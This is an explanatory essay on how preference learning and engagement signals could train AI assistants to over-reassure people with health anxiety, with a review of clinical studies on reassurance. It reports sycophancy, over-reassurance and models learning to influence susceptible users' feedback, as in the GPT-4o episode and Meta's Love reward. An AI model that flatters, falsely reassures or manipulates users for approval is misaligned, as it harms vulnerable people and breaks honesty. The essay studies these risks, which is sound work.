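# When a user's anxiety is the signal being optimized in preference learning

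## How AI assistants learn from people's choices and ratings

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's comparisons, ratings or behaviour so that it produces more of what they favour. The companies behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI use it, alongside other methods, to turn a model that continues text into one that gives answers people find useful. It works well as long as people favour the answers that are good for them. But a person with health anxiety, a persistent and excessive worry about having or getting a serious illness, may favour whichever answer ends the fear soonest.

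In a hypothetical case, a man lies awake because his calf keeps twitching. He has read that twitching can be a sign of ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and he asks an assistant whether he has it. The app shows him two answers and asks which he prefers. One says flatly that he does not have ALS and can go to sleep. The other says that twitching without weakness is common and usually harmless, that nobody can rule out a disease from a typed description, and that he should see a doctor if his leg grows weak or the twitching doesn't stop. He picks the first answer and feels better.

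The developer now has a record of one question, two answers and the user's preference. It doesn't show how frightened he was, or that he woke at six and asked again. The answer he chose is an example of over-reassurance, because it gives more certainty than the facts allow.

### From a choice to a changed model

Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text, then train it further on examples of good answers written by people or other models. Most preference learning happens in the next stage, called reinforcement learning. In this stage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

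This takes far more ratings than people could ever give. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements and fit a reward model to them, a second model that predicts which answers people will favour. For comparisons between two answers the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability that people pick A depends only on the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores 1 higher than B, they pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 2 higher, about 88%.

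Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The quantity minimized there is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this quantity across all the comparisons. Meta's reward model takes in the conversation so far as well as the answer, so it can give flat certainty a high score after a frightened message and a low score after a calm one, if people's choices differ in that way.

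The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, but limits this training because the reward model is an approximation, and its scores become unreliable for answers unlike those it has seen. Meta had this problem with the twelfth version of its social chat model. The reward model scored the new version's answers higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time on prompts from real users, compared with the usual 50–65%. But in a live test, the new version lowered one of Meta's two measures of engagement by 2.9% and left the other almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues now treat a very high win rate on the reward model as a warning.

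The usual brake is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the assistant's policy (the probability it gives to each possible answer), π_ref is the policy of the starting model, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of drifting. The policy that does best under this penalty has a simple form:

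π(answer) is proportional to π_ref(answer) × exp(r/β)

Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A shows why. Per unit of probability moved, the expected reward changes by r_A − r_B. The penalty changes by β times the difference between how far A and B have already risen above their starting probabilities, on a logarithmic scale. At the best policy, these two changes are equal for every pair of answers, which gives the formula.

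Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of people in the position of the man with the twitching calf choose the flatly certain answer over the measured one. The gap in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the starting model gives the flat answer 20% of the time and the measured answer otherwise. With β at 1, the best policy gives the flat answer 27% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 94% of the time. A modest majority among the raters can therefore turn into nearly uniform behaviour in the assistant if the developer penalizes drift from the starting model only weakly. Real training runs stop short of this optimum.

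Developers can also skip the separate reward model, for example by using direct preference optimization (DPO). Because the best policy is the starting model reweighted by reward, a developer can calculate an answer's reward from its probability under the policy, π, and under the starting model, π_ref. The reward is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, which is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the developer train the assistant on the comparisons in one step.

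DPO still needs pairs of answers, but users usually give a thumbs-up to one answer at a time. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers generally get free user feedback in this form. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can use these single ratings. It takes individual answers labeled good or bad, and raises the probability of the good ones and lowers that of the bad ones relative to the starting model. If the man had seen only the flat answer and given it a thumbs-up, KTO could have used that rating, but the data would not have included the measured answer he might have received instead.

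### Annotators, users and engagement

These methods all depend on approval, which developers get from several sources. Paid annotators judge answers, usually by written guidelines and often in conversations that concern somebody else. An annotator comparing the two answers about ALS has no twitching calf and no particular reason to be afraid. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, describes human feedback as still central to this part of training, though developers have added much else. At Meta, Nie and colleagues made annotators' comparisons the main reward because data on users' behaviour stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. However, they asked those annotators to rank answers by how engaging they were.

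User feedback comes from people using the product, who rate an answer with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, or choose between two answers. Williams and colleagues say it appeals to developers because it is free, fits their commercial interest in satisfying customers, and could produce an assistant suited to each person. OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and teaches models to apply them with the help of signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days, had added another reward signal based on these ratings.

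Choices between two answers have probably mattered more. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the blogger ziyunli quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers to compare "millions of times a day", and OpenAI trained the model on data distilled from their choices. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still wanted more of them and called for "better use of user signals" in a memo to staff. Tangermann describes the memo in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, drawing on the same newspaper's reporting.

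Meta has published the most detailed account of a reward built from users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart (a "Love" reaction) on an answer. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages, mostly in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which they bond with the AI, and often to end a chat warmly. The researchers then trained three versions of an assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but a weight on Love of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the middle version drew 9.7% more Love reactions than the version without the signal. The strongest drew 28% more, but its tone became more "bubbly" and its helpfulness and safety scores dropped. Training too hard on this signal produced assistants that closed with lines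 like "Bye! Sending Love!"

Anthropic discloses less. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company states that it may train on a chat if the user sends feedback on it, for instance with the thumb buttons, or otherwise allows it. The company also lists preference data among the materials for reinforcement learning, but it does not specify whether a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is itself ever used as a reward.

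An engagement signal is behaviour that a developer takes as a sign of approval, such as a longer conversation or a return visit, whether or not the user meant it as a judgement. Han and colleagues name continuing the chat and coming back the next day as possible signals. They chose the Love reaction partly because it was associated with continued use. When Love reactions on a person's first day were 10 percentage points more frequent, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Nie and colleagues tried five kinds of user signal and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. They used both to select training examples and left open how best to use such signals as a reward. The ten-minute measure counts it as a success when a frightened user asks the same question again after five minutes.

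Engagement can also shape an assistant when developers decide which version to release. In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to some users at random and compares them with users of the old one. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day A/B tests on eight versions of Meta's social chat model, and seven of the versions raised engagement. The largest rise was 19.4% in "depth", the amount of engagement per active user. Li (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, calls such experiments "the decision standard for user engagement" and draws on 27 of them from a deployed assistant. Before a launch, OpenAI runs small A/B tests and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. When it introduced GPT-5, OpenAI also said that it continuously trains the router, which decides which model will answer, on signals such as users switching models. A version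 that keeps anxious people asking questions could do better in an A/B test even if nobody had trained it on their ratings.

### Written principles, AI feedback and what stays secret

Not all training depends on what people like. Anthropic trains Claude on a long statement of intended values and conduct, and Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that this document has "a crucial role" in the process. According to Fortune (2026), the model criticizes and revises its own answers using the principles, so training does not rely on human feedback alone. AI feedback is the broader term for methods in which a model, instead of a person, rates answers, often against written principles, and the developer trains on those ratings. Users' anxiety does not directly affect the ratings, but this kind of training can discourage over-reassurance only if the principles, or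 the model's reading of them, cover it.

Developers mostly keep secret how much weight each source carries. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of reward signals and their relative weighting shape how a model behaves. It names the considerations (correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with the Model Spec, whether users like the answer) but not the weights. Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a requirement that developers publish a summary of their training data, but this has helped only a little. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, but mentions neither ratings nor thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* is no more specific. It says that ChatGPT improves by further training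 on conversations, unless the user opts out. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. It gives the GPT-6 Astra summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and the Claude Opus 5 summary a C and a D+.

There is good evidence that Meta and OpenAI have rewarded models for pleasing users and made those models available to the public. Outsiders cannot tell how much such rewards shape the assistants of late 2026.

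### Sycophancy

The best-known fault that researchers trace to human approval is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sharma and colleagues use the word in roughly this way. In 2025 OpenAI broadened the term to include validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Anthropic measures sycophancy with an automatic classifier. In the company's description, quoted by the programmer Willison, the classifier checks whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit, and speaks frankly regardless of what the person wants to hear.

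Over-reassurance doesn't fit the narrow definition well. The man with the twitching calf fears that he has ALS, and the flat answer contradicts him. A test that measures only agreement with the user's stated belief would pass this answer, and might even reward it for disagreeing. But the answer still panders to his wish to be told that he is safe. Anthropic's criterion of frankness comes closer to catching this than a count of agreements does.

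### The argument in four claims

The worry about anxious users depends on four claims all being true. Researchers have studied parts of this chain, but no study has yet traced the whole chain from an anxious person's rating to a changed model to a more anxious person.

1. Fear makes people favour relief. Relief is the short-lived fall in anxiety after a reassuring answer. The claim is that a frightened person tends to choose, rate highly or return to the answer that brings it, and does so because of the fear. A choice, rating or return visit that the user's fear at that moment mainly explains is a distress-driven signal.

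2. Relief can part from reflective interest, which is what the same person would endorse when calm, informed and aware of how the answer affected them later. Clinicians have a specific reason to expect this in anxiety: reassurance can wear off and leave the person needing more of it. If relief and reflective interest always coincided, a model trained on frightened people's ratings would simply be giving them good answers.

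3. Signals shaped by fear reach training. They might not. A developer could rely on calm annotators, or filter out conversations about health, or never turn a thumb into a reward. The claim covers indirect routes as well, such as a release decision that rests on how long people kept talking.

4. Training finds and amplifies what those signals reward. Williams and colleagues put the general point strongly: a system trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any means available. Applied to anxiety, the claim is that a model need not contain any plan to exploit fear. It is enough that over-reassuring answers score a little better with susceptible users, those whom someone can lead to give positive feedback to an answer that harms them, and that the model can pick such users out by the way they write.

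## Why reassurance relieves anxiety and then brings it back

Whether a comforting answer harms a frightened person depends on what happens to the fear after the first few minutes. Psychologists have studied this for about forty years, almost always with a doctor or relative giving the comfort. Their findings bear mainly on the claim that relief can fail to serve a person's reflective interest, and some also bear on the claim that fear makes people favour relief.

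### Health anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with health anxiety tend to read everyday bodily sensations as signs of serious disease, and the worry crowds out other parts of their lives. They repeatedly seek reassurance by seeing doctors, asking relatives or reading about illnesses. *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient* (Stark, Kiely and colleagues, 2004) describes the condition in roughly these terms. Older papers call its severe form hypochondriasis. A person can have both health anxiety and a real disease. Stark and colleagues found that about a third of 95 people whose cancer was in remission scored as high for health anxiety as patients at a psychology clinic.

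Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) combines recurring, unwanted thoughts with acts, such as washing or checking, that the person repeats to relieve the distress. Asking for reassurance can be one of these acts. For example, a woman who fears she left the gas on asks her husband whether it is off, then asks again a few minutes later. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2017), in *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, point out that people with OCD usually recognize that their fears may well be unfounded. People with health anxiety think their fears are reasonable, so asking an expert seems like common sense to them.

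### Asking for information, reassurance or support

Reassurance-seeking means asking again for confirmation that something one fears is not true. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health* (Manrique-Millones, García-Serna and colleagues, 2023) quotes a definition from earlier research in which the person asks about safety "despite having already received this information". The man with the twitching calf wanted information the first time he typed his question. When he woke at six and asked again, with no new symptom, he was seeking reassurance. If his leg had grown weak overnight, the new question would have been an urgent request for information.

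Information-seeking and reassurance-seeking are hard to separate in practice. In *Development and psychometric properties of the health anxiety behavior inventory*, researchers asked 204 people in a therapy trial about their health-anxious behaviour. People who sought a lot of information also tended to seek a lot of reassurance, so the analysis put both on a single scale.

Halldorsson and Salkovskis define seeking support as trying to get encouragement, confidence or help to cope with distress. Someone who seeks reassurance instead wants to feel more certain of being safe, and turns to a person who seems to have the facts. A user who writes "Do I have ALS?" is seeking reassurance, while one who writes "I'm terrified about my leg, can you help me get through tonight?" is seeking support without asking whether they have ALS.

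The two psychologists interviewed twenty British patients who sought reassurance excessively, ten with OCD and ten with health anxiety. Seven of those with health anxiety could not think of a time when they had sought support for it, compared with one of those with OCD. Five of the seven considered reassurance a form of support and so saw no difference between the two, even after the interviewer explained the definitions and gave examples. The patients with OCD who had sought support found it helpful, asked for it only occasionally, and said that others gave it gladly.

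The sample was small and entirely white, and no second researcher independently coded all the interviews. But if the finding holds more widely, many health-anxious people ask for certainty because it hasn't occurred to them to ask for anything else.

### The cycle

The cycle starts with a perceived threat, such as a twitch or an intrusive thought. The person asks somebody about it, gets a comforting answer and feels relief. Then a doubt appears and leads to a new question, and the cycle repeats. One woman with health anxiety told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that as soon as she left the consulting room, she would think of something else she should have asked and would need another appointment. A woman with OCD described relief and then a feeling "like getting grabbed in the guts again".

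Eight of the ten patients in each group sought reassurance every day. When they couldn't get it, most either kept asking until they did or asked someone else. Relatives eventually get frustrated, as half the patients in each group had noticed, but a chatbot will answer the same question at any hour.

The patients with OCD listened closely to the answers, and some watched the other person's face for signs of lying. The patients with health anxiety paid less attention, and some dismissed an answer almost at once if it wasn't the one they wanted. In a similar finding about OCD, *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Haciomeroglu, 2020) surveyed 53 patients and found that those with more severe symptoms took more care while seeking reassurance.

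All ten patients with OCD said that reassurance usually made them feel better, but only half of those with health anxiety did. This fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that people keep asking because asking brings relief. Occasional relief can also sustain a habit, but some of these patients may have been asking mainly because not asking felt dangerous.

### Why people keep asking

One explanation is negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant. Anxiety falls after the person asks for reassurance, so they ask again the next time the fear comes. *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997) adds that the same process affects the doctor, who is rewarded for giving reassurance when the patient visibly relaxes. A hospital specialist who never sees the patient again doesn't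 find out that the worry came back. Similarly, a developer who collects a thumbs-up a minute after the answer doesn't learn from it whether the worry came back later.

Other psychologists see reassurance-seeking as a safety behaviour, something people do to prevent a feared disaster. If the man with the twitching calf gets through the night after the assistant tells him he is fine, he may conclude that he needed the reassurance. He doesn't learn that the fear would have faded by itself, or that he could have coped with it. Stark and colleagues compare this to a phobia, in which avoiding the feared thing brings relief at the time but prolongs the phobia.

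This account goes back to *Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance* (Salkovskis and Warwick, 1986), which classed reassurance-seeking, like checking one's body, as a kind of avoidance. Salkovskis and Warwick measured the short- and long-term effects of medical reassurance in two single-case experiments, and the results fitted their model. Treatment that cut out reassurance worked quickly. Two cases are too few to show how often the model holds.

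The psychologist Stanley Rachman and others have likened reassurance-seeking in OCD to compulsive checking, but asking can also shift responsibility for the feared harm to someone else. Seven of Halldorsson and Salkovskis's ten patients with OCD gave this as a motive. One would pretend that something was wrong with a tap so that someone else would look at it, and she would not have been the last person to check if the bathroom flooded. An earlier interview study by Parrish and Radomsky also found that reassurance is an exchange in which patients try to get it in the form they need.

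The remaining explanation is intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find not knowing unbearable in itself. No honest answer can reduce the chance of disease to zero, so someone who cannot stand the doubt that is left will ask about that too. Meyer (2020), in *Is Everything Really Okay?*, surveyed 105 people aged 18 to 30 at a university. Intolerance of uncertainty and a general tendency to be anxious each predicted how much reassurance they sought, after controlling for depression. When Meyer put all three measures into one analysis, only intolerance of uncertainty still predicted reassurance seeking.

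This may explain OCD better than health anxiety, though. In the interviews, six of the ten patients with OCD said they needed certainty, and none of those with health anxiety did. The patients with health anxiety more often said they just wanted to feel better.

These explanations are compatible, but they imply different faults in an answer. If negative reinforcement is the main cause, even a careful, accurate answer could strengthen the habit if it brings relief. If the main problem is that people never learn they can cope, the answer matters less than whether they then live with the fear for a while. On the uncertainty account, an answer that expresses complete certainty is especially bad because nobody can supply that certainty for long.

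### What happens after a doctor says that nothing is wrong

Reassurance could fail in two ways. It might wear off, leaving the person about as anxious as before, or it might strengthen the anxiety, leaving them worse off than if they had not been reassured. In either case, a rating given at the moment of relief would overstate how good the answer was. But training on that rating would reward a harmful answer only in the second case, for which there is much less evidence.

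Lucock and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence that reassurance wears off. They followed 50 patients at an English hospital after a gastroscopy, an examination of the stomach with a camera, had found nothing serious. A physician told each patient the result straight away, and all 49 whose answers were recorded said they felt reassured. The researchers grouped the patients by low, medium or high health anxiety, using a questionnaire from a week earlier. Worry about health fell in all three groups. In the high group it was back near its earlier level within 24 hours and was still there a year later, while the other two groups stayed relieved for at least a month. Questionnaire scores strongly predicted worry at one month (a correlation of 0.70), even after the researchers allowed for general anxiety.

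The sample was small, and the researchers chose some of their analyses after seeing the results. All 50 patients got reassurance, so nobody knows how worried they would have been without it. The high group's worry returned to its old level but did not rise above it.

Stark and colleagues looked for signs that reassurance does harm. They recorded two consecutive appointments for each of 95 cancer patients, and measured general anxiety before the first, just after it, a week later and before the second. Doctors gave some kind of reassurance in 97% of the appointments. Anxiety fell after the first appointment whatever form the reassurance took, but had returned to its starting level by the second.

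The amount of reassurance made no difference to the immediate fall in anxiety either. So perhaps the patients were just relieved that the appointment was over, and the later rise may have been dread of the next one. Stark and colleagues accept that some of the anxiety they measured could have been anticipation.

Their evidence of harm concerns unprompted reassurance, such as a doctor saying "you look well" before the patient has raised a concern. Among the most anxious patients, those who received more of it became more anxious by the next appointment, and those who received less became calmer. Doctors didn't offer more of this reassurance to patients who scored as more anxious, which is evidence against the explanation that they were responding to visible anxiety. Promising a plan, such as further tests, was also followed by higher anxiety a week later.

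I would not put much weight on the harm finding alone, however.

It comes from one of several analyses of observational data, and it depended on the patients' general anxiety, whereas the theory predicts that health anxiety matters most.

### Tests that come back clear

Randomized trials give better evidence of cause, because they compare patients who had a test with similar patients who did not. Rolfe and Burton (2013), in *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease*, reviewed 14 such trials with 3,828 patients, most of whom had indigestion or back pain. Testing had no clear effect on worry about illness beyond three months (odds ratio 0.87, where 1 means no difference; 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39). Only three trials measured this, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate benefit. Two trials measured general anxiety and found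 no significant benefit.

Rolfe and Burton suggest that the patients did feel relief but that it was gone by the time anyone measured it, weeks or months later. In one of the back-pain trials, a spinal X-ray had no discernible effect on patients' concern, yet they were willing to pay for the reassurance of a normal result and would probably have given the X-ray a thumbs-up if asked to rate it.

Other results in the review don't fit the harmful cycle. After setting aside two outlying trials, Rolfe and Burton found that patients who had a test went back to the doctor slightly less often (an odds ratio of 0.77), although doctors had to test 16 to 26 people to prevent one visit. If reassurance fed the need for more, these patients should have gone back more often. In a trial of brain scans for chronic headache, testing reduced concern more in highly anxious patients than in calmer ones, which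 is hard to reconcile with the gastroscopy study.

### Everyday anxiety and online searches

*Is everything really okay?* (Meyer, Silva and Curry, 2023), a 14-day diary study of 104 young adults, found that daily anxiety and reassurance-seeking rose and fell together. This fits the idea that fear drives people to ask, but the same pattern would appear if asking made them anxious or if a bad day caused both. In Meyer's earlier thesis, people who sought more reassurance on average reported more unpleasant social events the next day, but seeking more than usual on a given day didn't predict more of these events the next day. The thesis didn't test whether reassurance-seeking predicted anxiety the next day.

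*Excessive reassurance seeking and anxiety pathology* (2012) has better evidence on whether reassurance-seeking leads to anxiety or the reverse. Researchers questioned undergraduates twice, a month apart, and found that reassurance-seeking about general threats predicted changes in symptoms of generalized and social anxiety. But the students may have been seeking more reassurance because their anxiety was already getting worse.

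Some researchers draw stronger conclusions than such data support. Sun, Wrzus and Lv (2025), in *Excessive reassurance-seeking and anxiety among Chinese new urban older adults*, conclude that reassurance-seeking "exacerbates anxiety", but they surveyed 301 people only once and found a correlation of 0.13. They also asked about worry over whether other people cared for the respondent, not worry about illness.

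The evidence on searching for symptoms online is weaker still. Researchers call this searching cyberchondria when it becomes excessive and distressing. Manrique-Millones and colleagues surveyed 661 Peruvian adults about five ways of checking for COVID-19, including reading about symptoms online and watching videos. People who checked more were much more anxious about the virus (a correlation of 0.66). But the study surveyed people only once, and its scale combined searching with taking one's temperature and talking to doctors.

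A study listed on the registry site Syfrah (2017) has a more useful design. Its researchers planned to question people seven times a day for a week and compare their health anxiety before and after each online search. The entry contains no results, so for now the case that repeated searching works like repeated visits to a doctor rests mostly on how similar the two behaviours look.

### Reassurance that lasts

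Reassurance often ends the worry. In *‘The doctors were more knowledgeable about what I had’*, an interview study of people with respiratory infections, a British patient said she felt much better as soon as a doctor had listened to her chest and explained her symptoms. Such relief isn't pathological, and a person who rates such a visit highly is giving accurate feedback.

*Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance*, a 2007 trial by Petrie, Müller and colleagues, showed that doctors can make reassurance last longer. The researchers randomly assigned 92 patients with chest pain to one of three kinds of preparation for a heart test: the usual instructions, a pamphlet on what a normal result would mean, or the pamphlet and a short talk with a psychologist. Among patients whose results were normal, 69% of those who had the talk still felt reassured a month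 later, compared with 40% of those who had only the pamphlet and 35% of those who had the usual instructions. Of those who had the talk, 17% still had chest pain, compared with 36% of those who had the usual instructions. "Reassured" meant scoring above the median for the whole sample. The trial was small, and it didn't select patients for health anxiety.

Other studies have found similar results. The review *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms* describes 110 people with irritable bowel syndrome whose anxiety and fear of cancer fell over a series of consultations. It helped if they saw the same doctor throughout and if the doctor understood what they thought was causing their symptoms. A paper by Traeger and colleagues, quoted on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, found that structured education reassured patients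 with low back pain better than usual care.

In most of these cases the patient got an explanation as well as a verdict. An explanation can still help when the next twinge comes and the verdict is out of date. *Reconceptualizing negative endoscopy as a positive contextual indicator*, a 2026 paper, similarly warns that relief after a clear endoscopy often fades within weeks if nobody explains the symptoms, especially in people who cannot tolerate uncertainty.

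Refusing reassurance can also do harm. All twenty patients in Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviews said they became more fearful when they couldn't get it, and some with OCD felt angry or abandoned. The two psychologists compare abrupt refusal to turning off the water for someone who washes compulsively, and would rather help patients learn to seek support instead. Some therapists, including Rachman, defend limited use of safety behaviours early in treatment because these can make a feared situation bearable enough to face. On that view, a comforting answer does no harm if it helps the person manage without another.

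### Who is at risk, and from what kind of reassurance

The harmful cycle is most plausible for people with marked health anxiety or OCD who already ask about the same fear repeatedly. It describes most people with a worrying symptom poorly. *The Outcome of Health Anxiety in Primary Care*, a two-year follow-up, found that severe health anxiety persisted and was associated with worse health and higher costs, while mild health anxiety had no significant effect on physical health or costs.

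Part of the link between health anxiety and failed reassurance comes from how researchers define the condition. According to *Cognitive therapy in the treatment of hypochondriasis*, the World Health Organization's 1992 criteria for a definite diagnosis included persistently refusing to accept reassurance from several doctors. A study that recruited patients using those criteria would almost certainly find that reassurance didn't work. Lucock and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking consecutive patients from a clinic, but their questionnaire also included items on reassurance-seeking.

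Reassurance is riskiest when it repeats the same answer to the same question, with no new symptom to discuss and no explanation the person can use later. The cancer study gives weaker evidence that it is also risky to comfort very anxious people before they have said what worries them. A first answer to a new worry is much less risky, particularly if it explains the symptom and when to see a doctor.

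AusDoc's *5 ways to help patients with health anxiety* quotes health anxiety researchers writing in the BMJ, who compare reassurance for these patients to "an addictive drug" that works at once and soon wears off. There is good evidence that the relief wears off, but much less that reassurance leaves people needing more of it. It is reasonable to infer from the theory that false certainty does extra harm to people with severe health anxiety, but the studies of doctors and tests did not examine this directly, since they did not compare a flatly certain answer with a measured one in this group.

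## What a rating given in fear measures

Suppose the man with the twitching calf gives the flat answer a thumbs-up a minute after reading it. The developer can't tell from the thumbs-up why he gave it. He may have judged the answer to be good because it was clear and to the point. He may have been relieved that his heart had stopped pounding. Or he may have thought about how the answer would serve him over the coming week, in which case his rating would be evidence about his reflective interest.

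For most requests, it hardly matters whether a rating measures immediate relief, accuracy or what the person would want on reflection. Someone who asks how to fill in a tax form is relieved to get a correct answer and still glad of it months later. But when someone is afraid, the answer that ends the fear fastest may be neither the most accurate nor the one they would want on reflection. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes thumbs-up ratings as a stand-in for a whole system of values, including accuracy and empathy, and warns that models trained on these ratings may learn to validate people's beliefs because validation feels good in the short term.

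### What ratings pick up besides relief

Ratings do carry information about quality. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had people with experience giving advice rank replies to personal problems posted on Reddit. Each person ranked the replies by what the advice-seeker would want now, and by what would help them make progress even if it was less comforting. In the first study, with 178 participants, models trained to imitate human advice gave bad advice, and it beat the standard model's advice only about a quarter of the time on either ranking.

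Among better replies, the two rankings differed slightly. In a second study, with 159 participants, a retrained model beat the standard one 49.5% of the time on immediate preference and 56.3% of the time on longer-term help, a gap of 6.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0). Participants also thought the retrained model's advice was more likely to do harm, which qualifies its advantage on longer-term help. They were judging strangers' problems, and nobody checked how the advice turned out. For a person reading about their own symptoms at night, the gap could be much larger or about the same.

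*PanicToCalm* (2025) gives a reason not to assume a large gap between what anxious people prefer and what counsellors consider appropriate. The paper introduces a counselling model for panic attacks and compares it with three others. Three people with counselling backgrounds chose the reply they thought more appropriate, and three people who had lived with panic or anxiety disorders chose the one they would prefer during an attack. Both groups favoured the new model. But there were only six raters, and the second group was presumably imagining a panic attack rather than having one.

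People can also feel comfortable during an interview that increases their distress. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), an AI system interviewed people for a psychiatric assessment. Of the 80 who answered questions about both distress and comfort, 15 agreed that the interview had increased their distress, and 11 of those 15 also agreed that they had felt comfortable. A single satisfaction score would not have shown this. The study did not measure distress before the interview, so the size of the increase is unknown.

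Some ratings reflect no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators who are unsure will still give a rating if they have to. It recommends asking about specific qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, instead of asking for one overall judgement, which is all a thumb button on a chat app collects.

### When the rating happens

Economists usually infer what an outcome is worth to people from what they choose. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this decision utility. They contrast it with experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels. Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten, so he has no preference between the toasters. Anyone who studied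 only his choices would conclude that they were equally good.

Preference data from frightened users can have the same gap for a different reason. At six in the morning, the man with the twitching calf may clearly remember that the midnight answer didn't keep him reassured, but the data includes only the choice he made at midnight because nobody asked him again.

Asking him to look back would help, though memory has its own faults. In one of the experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. 69% chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. People seem to judge a painful episode by its worst moment and its end, and almost ignore how long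 it lasted. Among patients who had a colonoscopy, the length of the procedure had practically no correlation (0.03) with how bad they later said it was.

If people judge chats the same way, they will give a good rating to a chat that ends in strong relief, however long they were afraid before it. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used short episodes in which people were passive, and none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments.

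Kahneman and colleagues propose a different standard, total utility, which adds up how the person feels at every moment and weights every hour equally. This can reverse a rating. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the man's distress at midnight is 8 out of 10. The flat answer lowers it to 2 for half an hour, then it returns to 8 until 6 a.m. The measured answer lowers it to 6, where it stays. Over the six hours, the flat answer gives him 45 point-hours of distress (0.5 × 2 + 5.5 × 8) and the measured answer 36. A rating given in the first half hour would still favour the flat answer.

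If the measured answer did nothing for him, he would go through 48 point-hours, and the flat answer would be better by this standard because it would give him half an hour without terror. Which set of numbers is closer to the truth depends on how long each kind of relief lasts.

Frightened people are also bad at predicting what they will want later. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a "hot" state, such as fear, pain or craving, overestimate how stable their present preferences are, while people in a "cold" state underestimate how much a hot state would change them. The reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment in which smokers predicted how much they would value smoking at a second session. Those who predicted in a cold state underestimated it.

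So the man may feel at midnight that he will always want a plain "no", and may have forgotten by noon how badly he wanted it.

### What each signal rewards

People choose between answers, or give a thumbs up or down, soon after reading, when relief is strongest. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) notes that immediate judgements rely on whatever stands out, while later ones can take account of consequences. For someone afraid of ALS, what stands out is whether the answer says they don't have it, so ratings favour certainty. A measured answer may lose approval for advising them to see a doctor if the leg grows weak, even though that advice is what makes it accurate.

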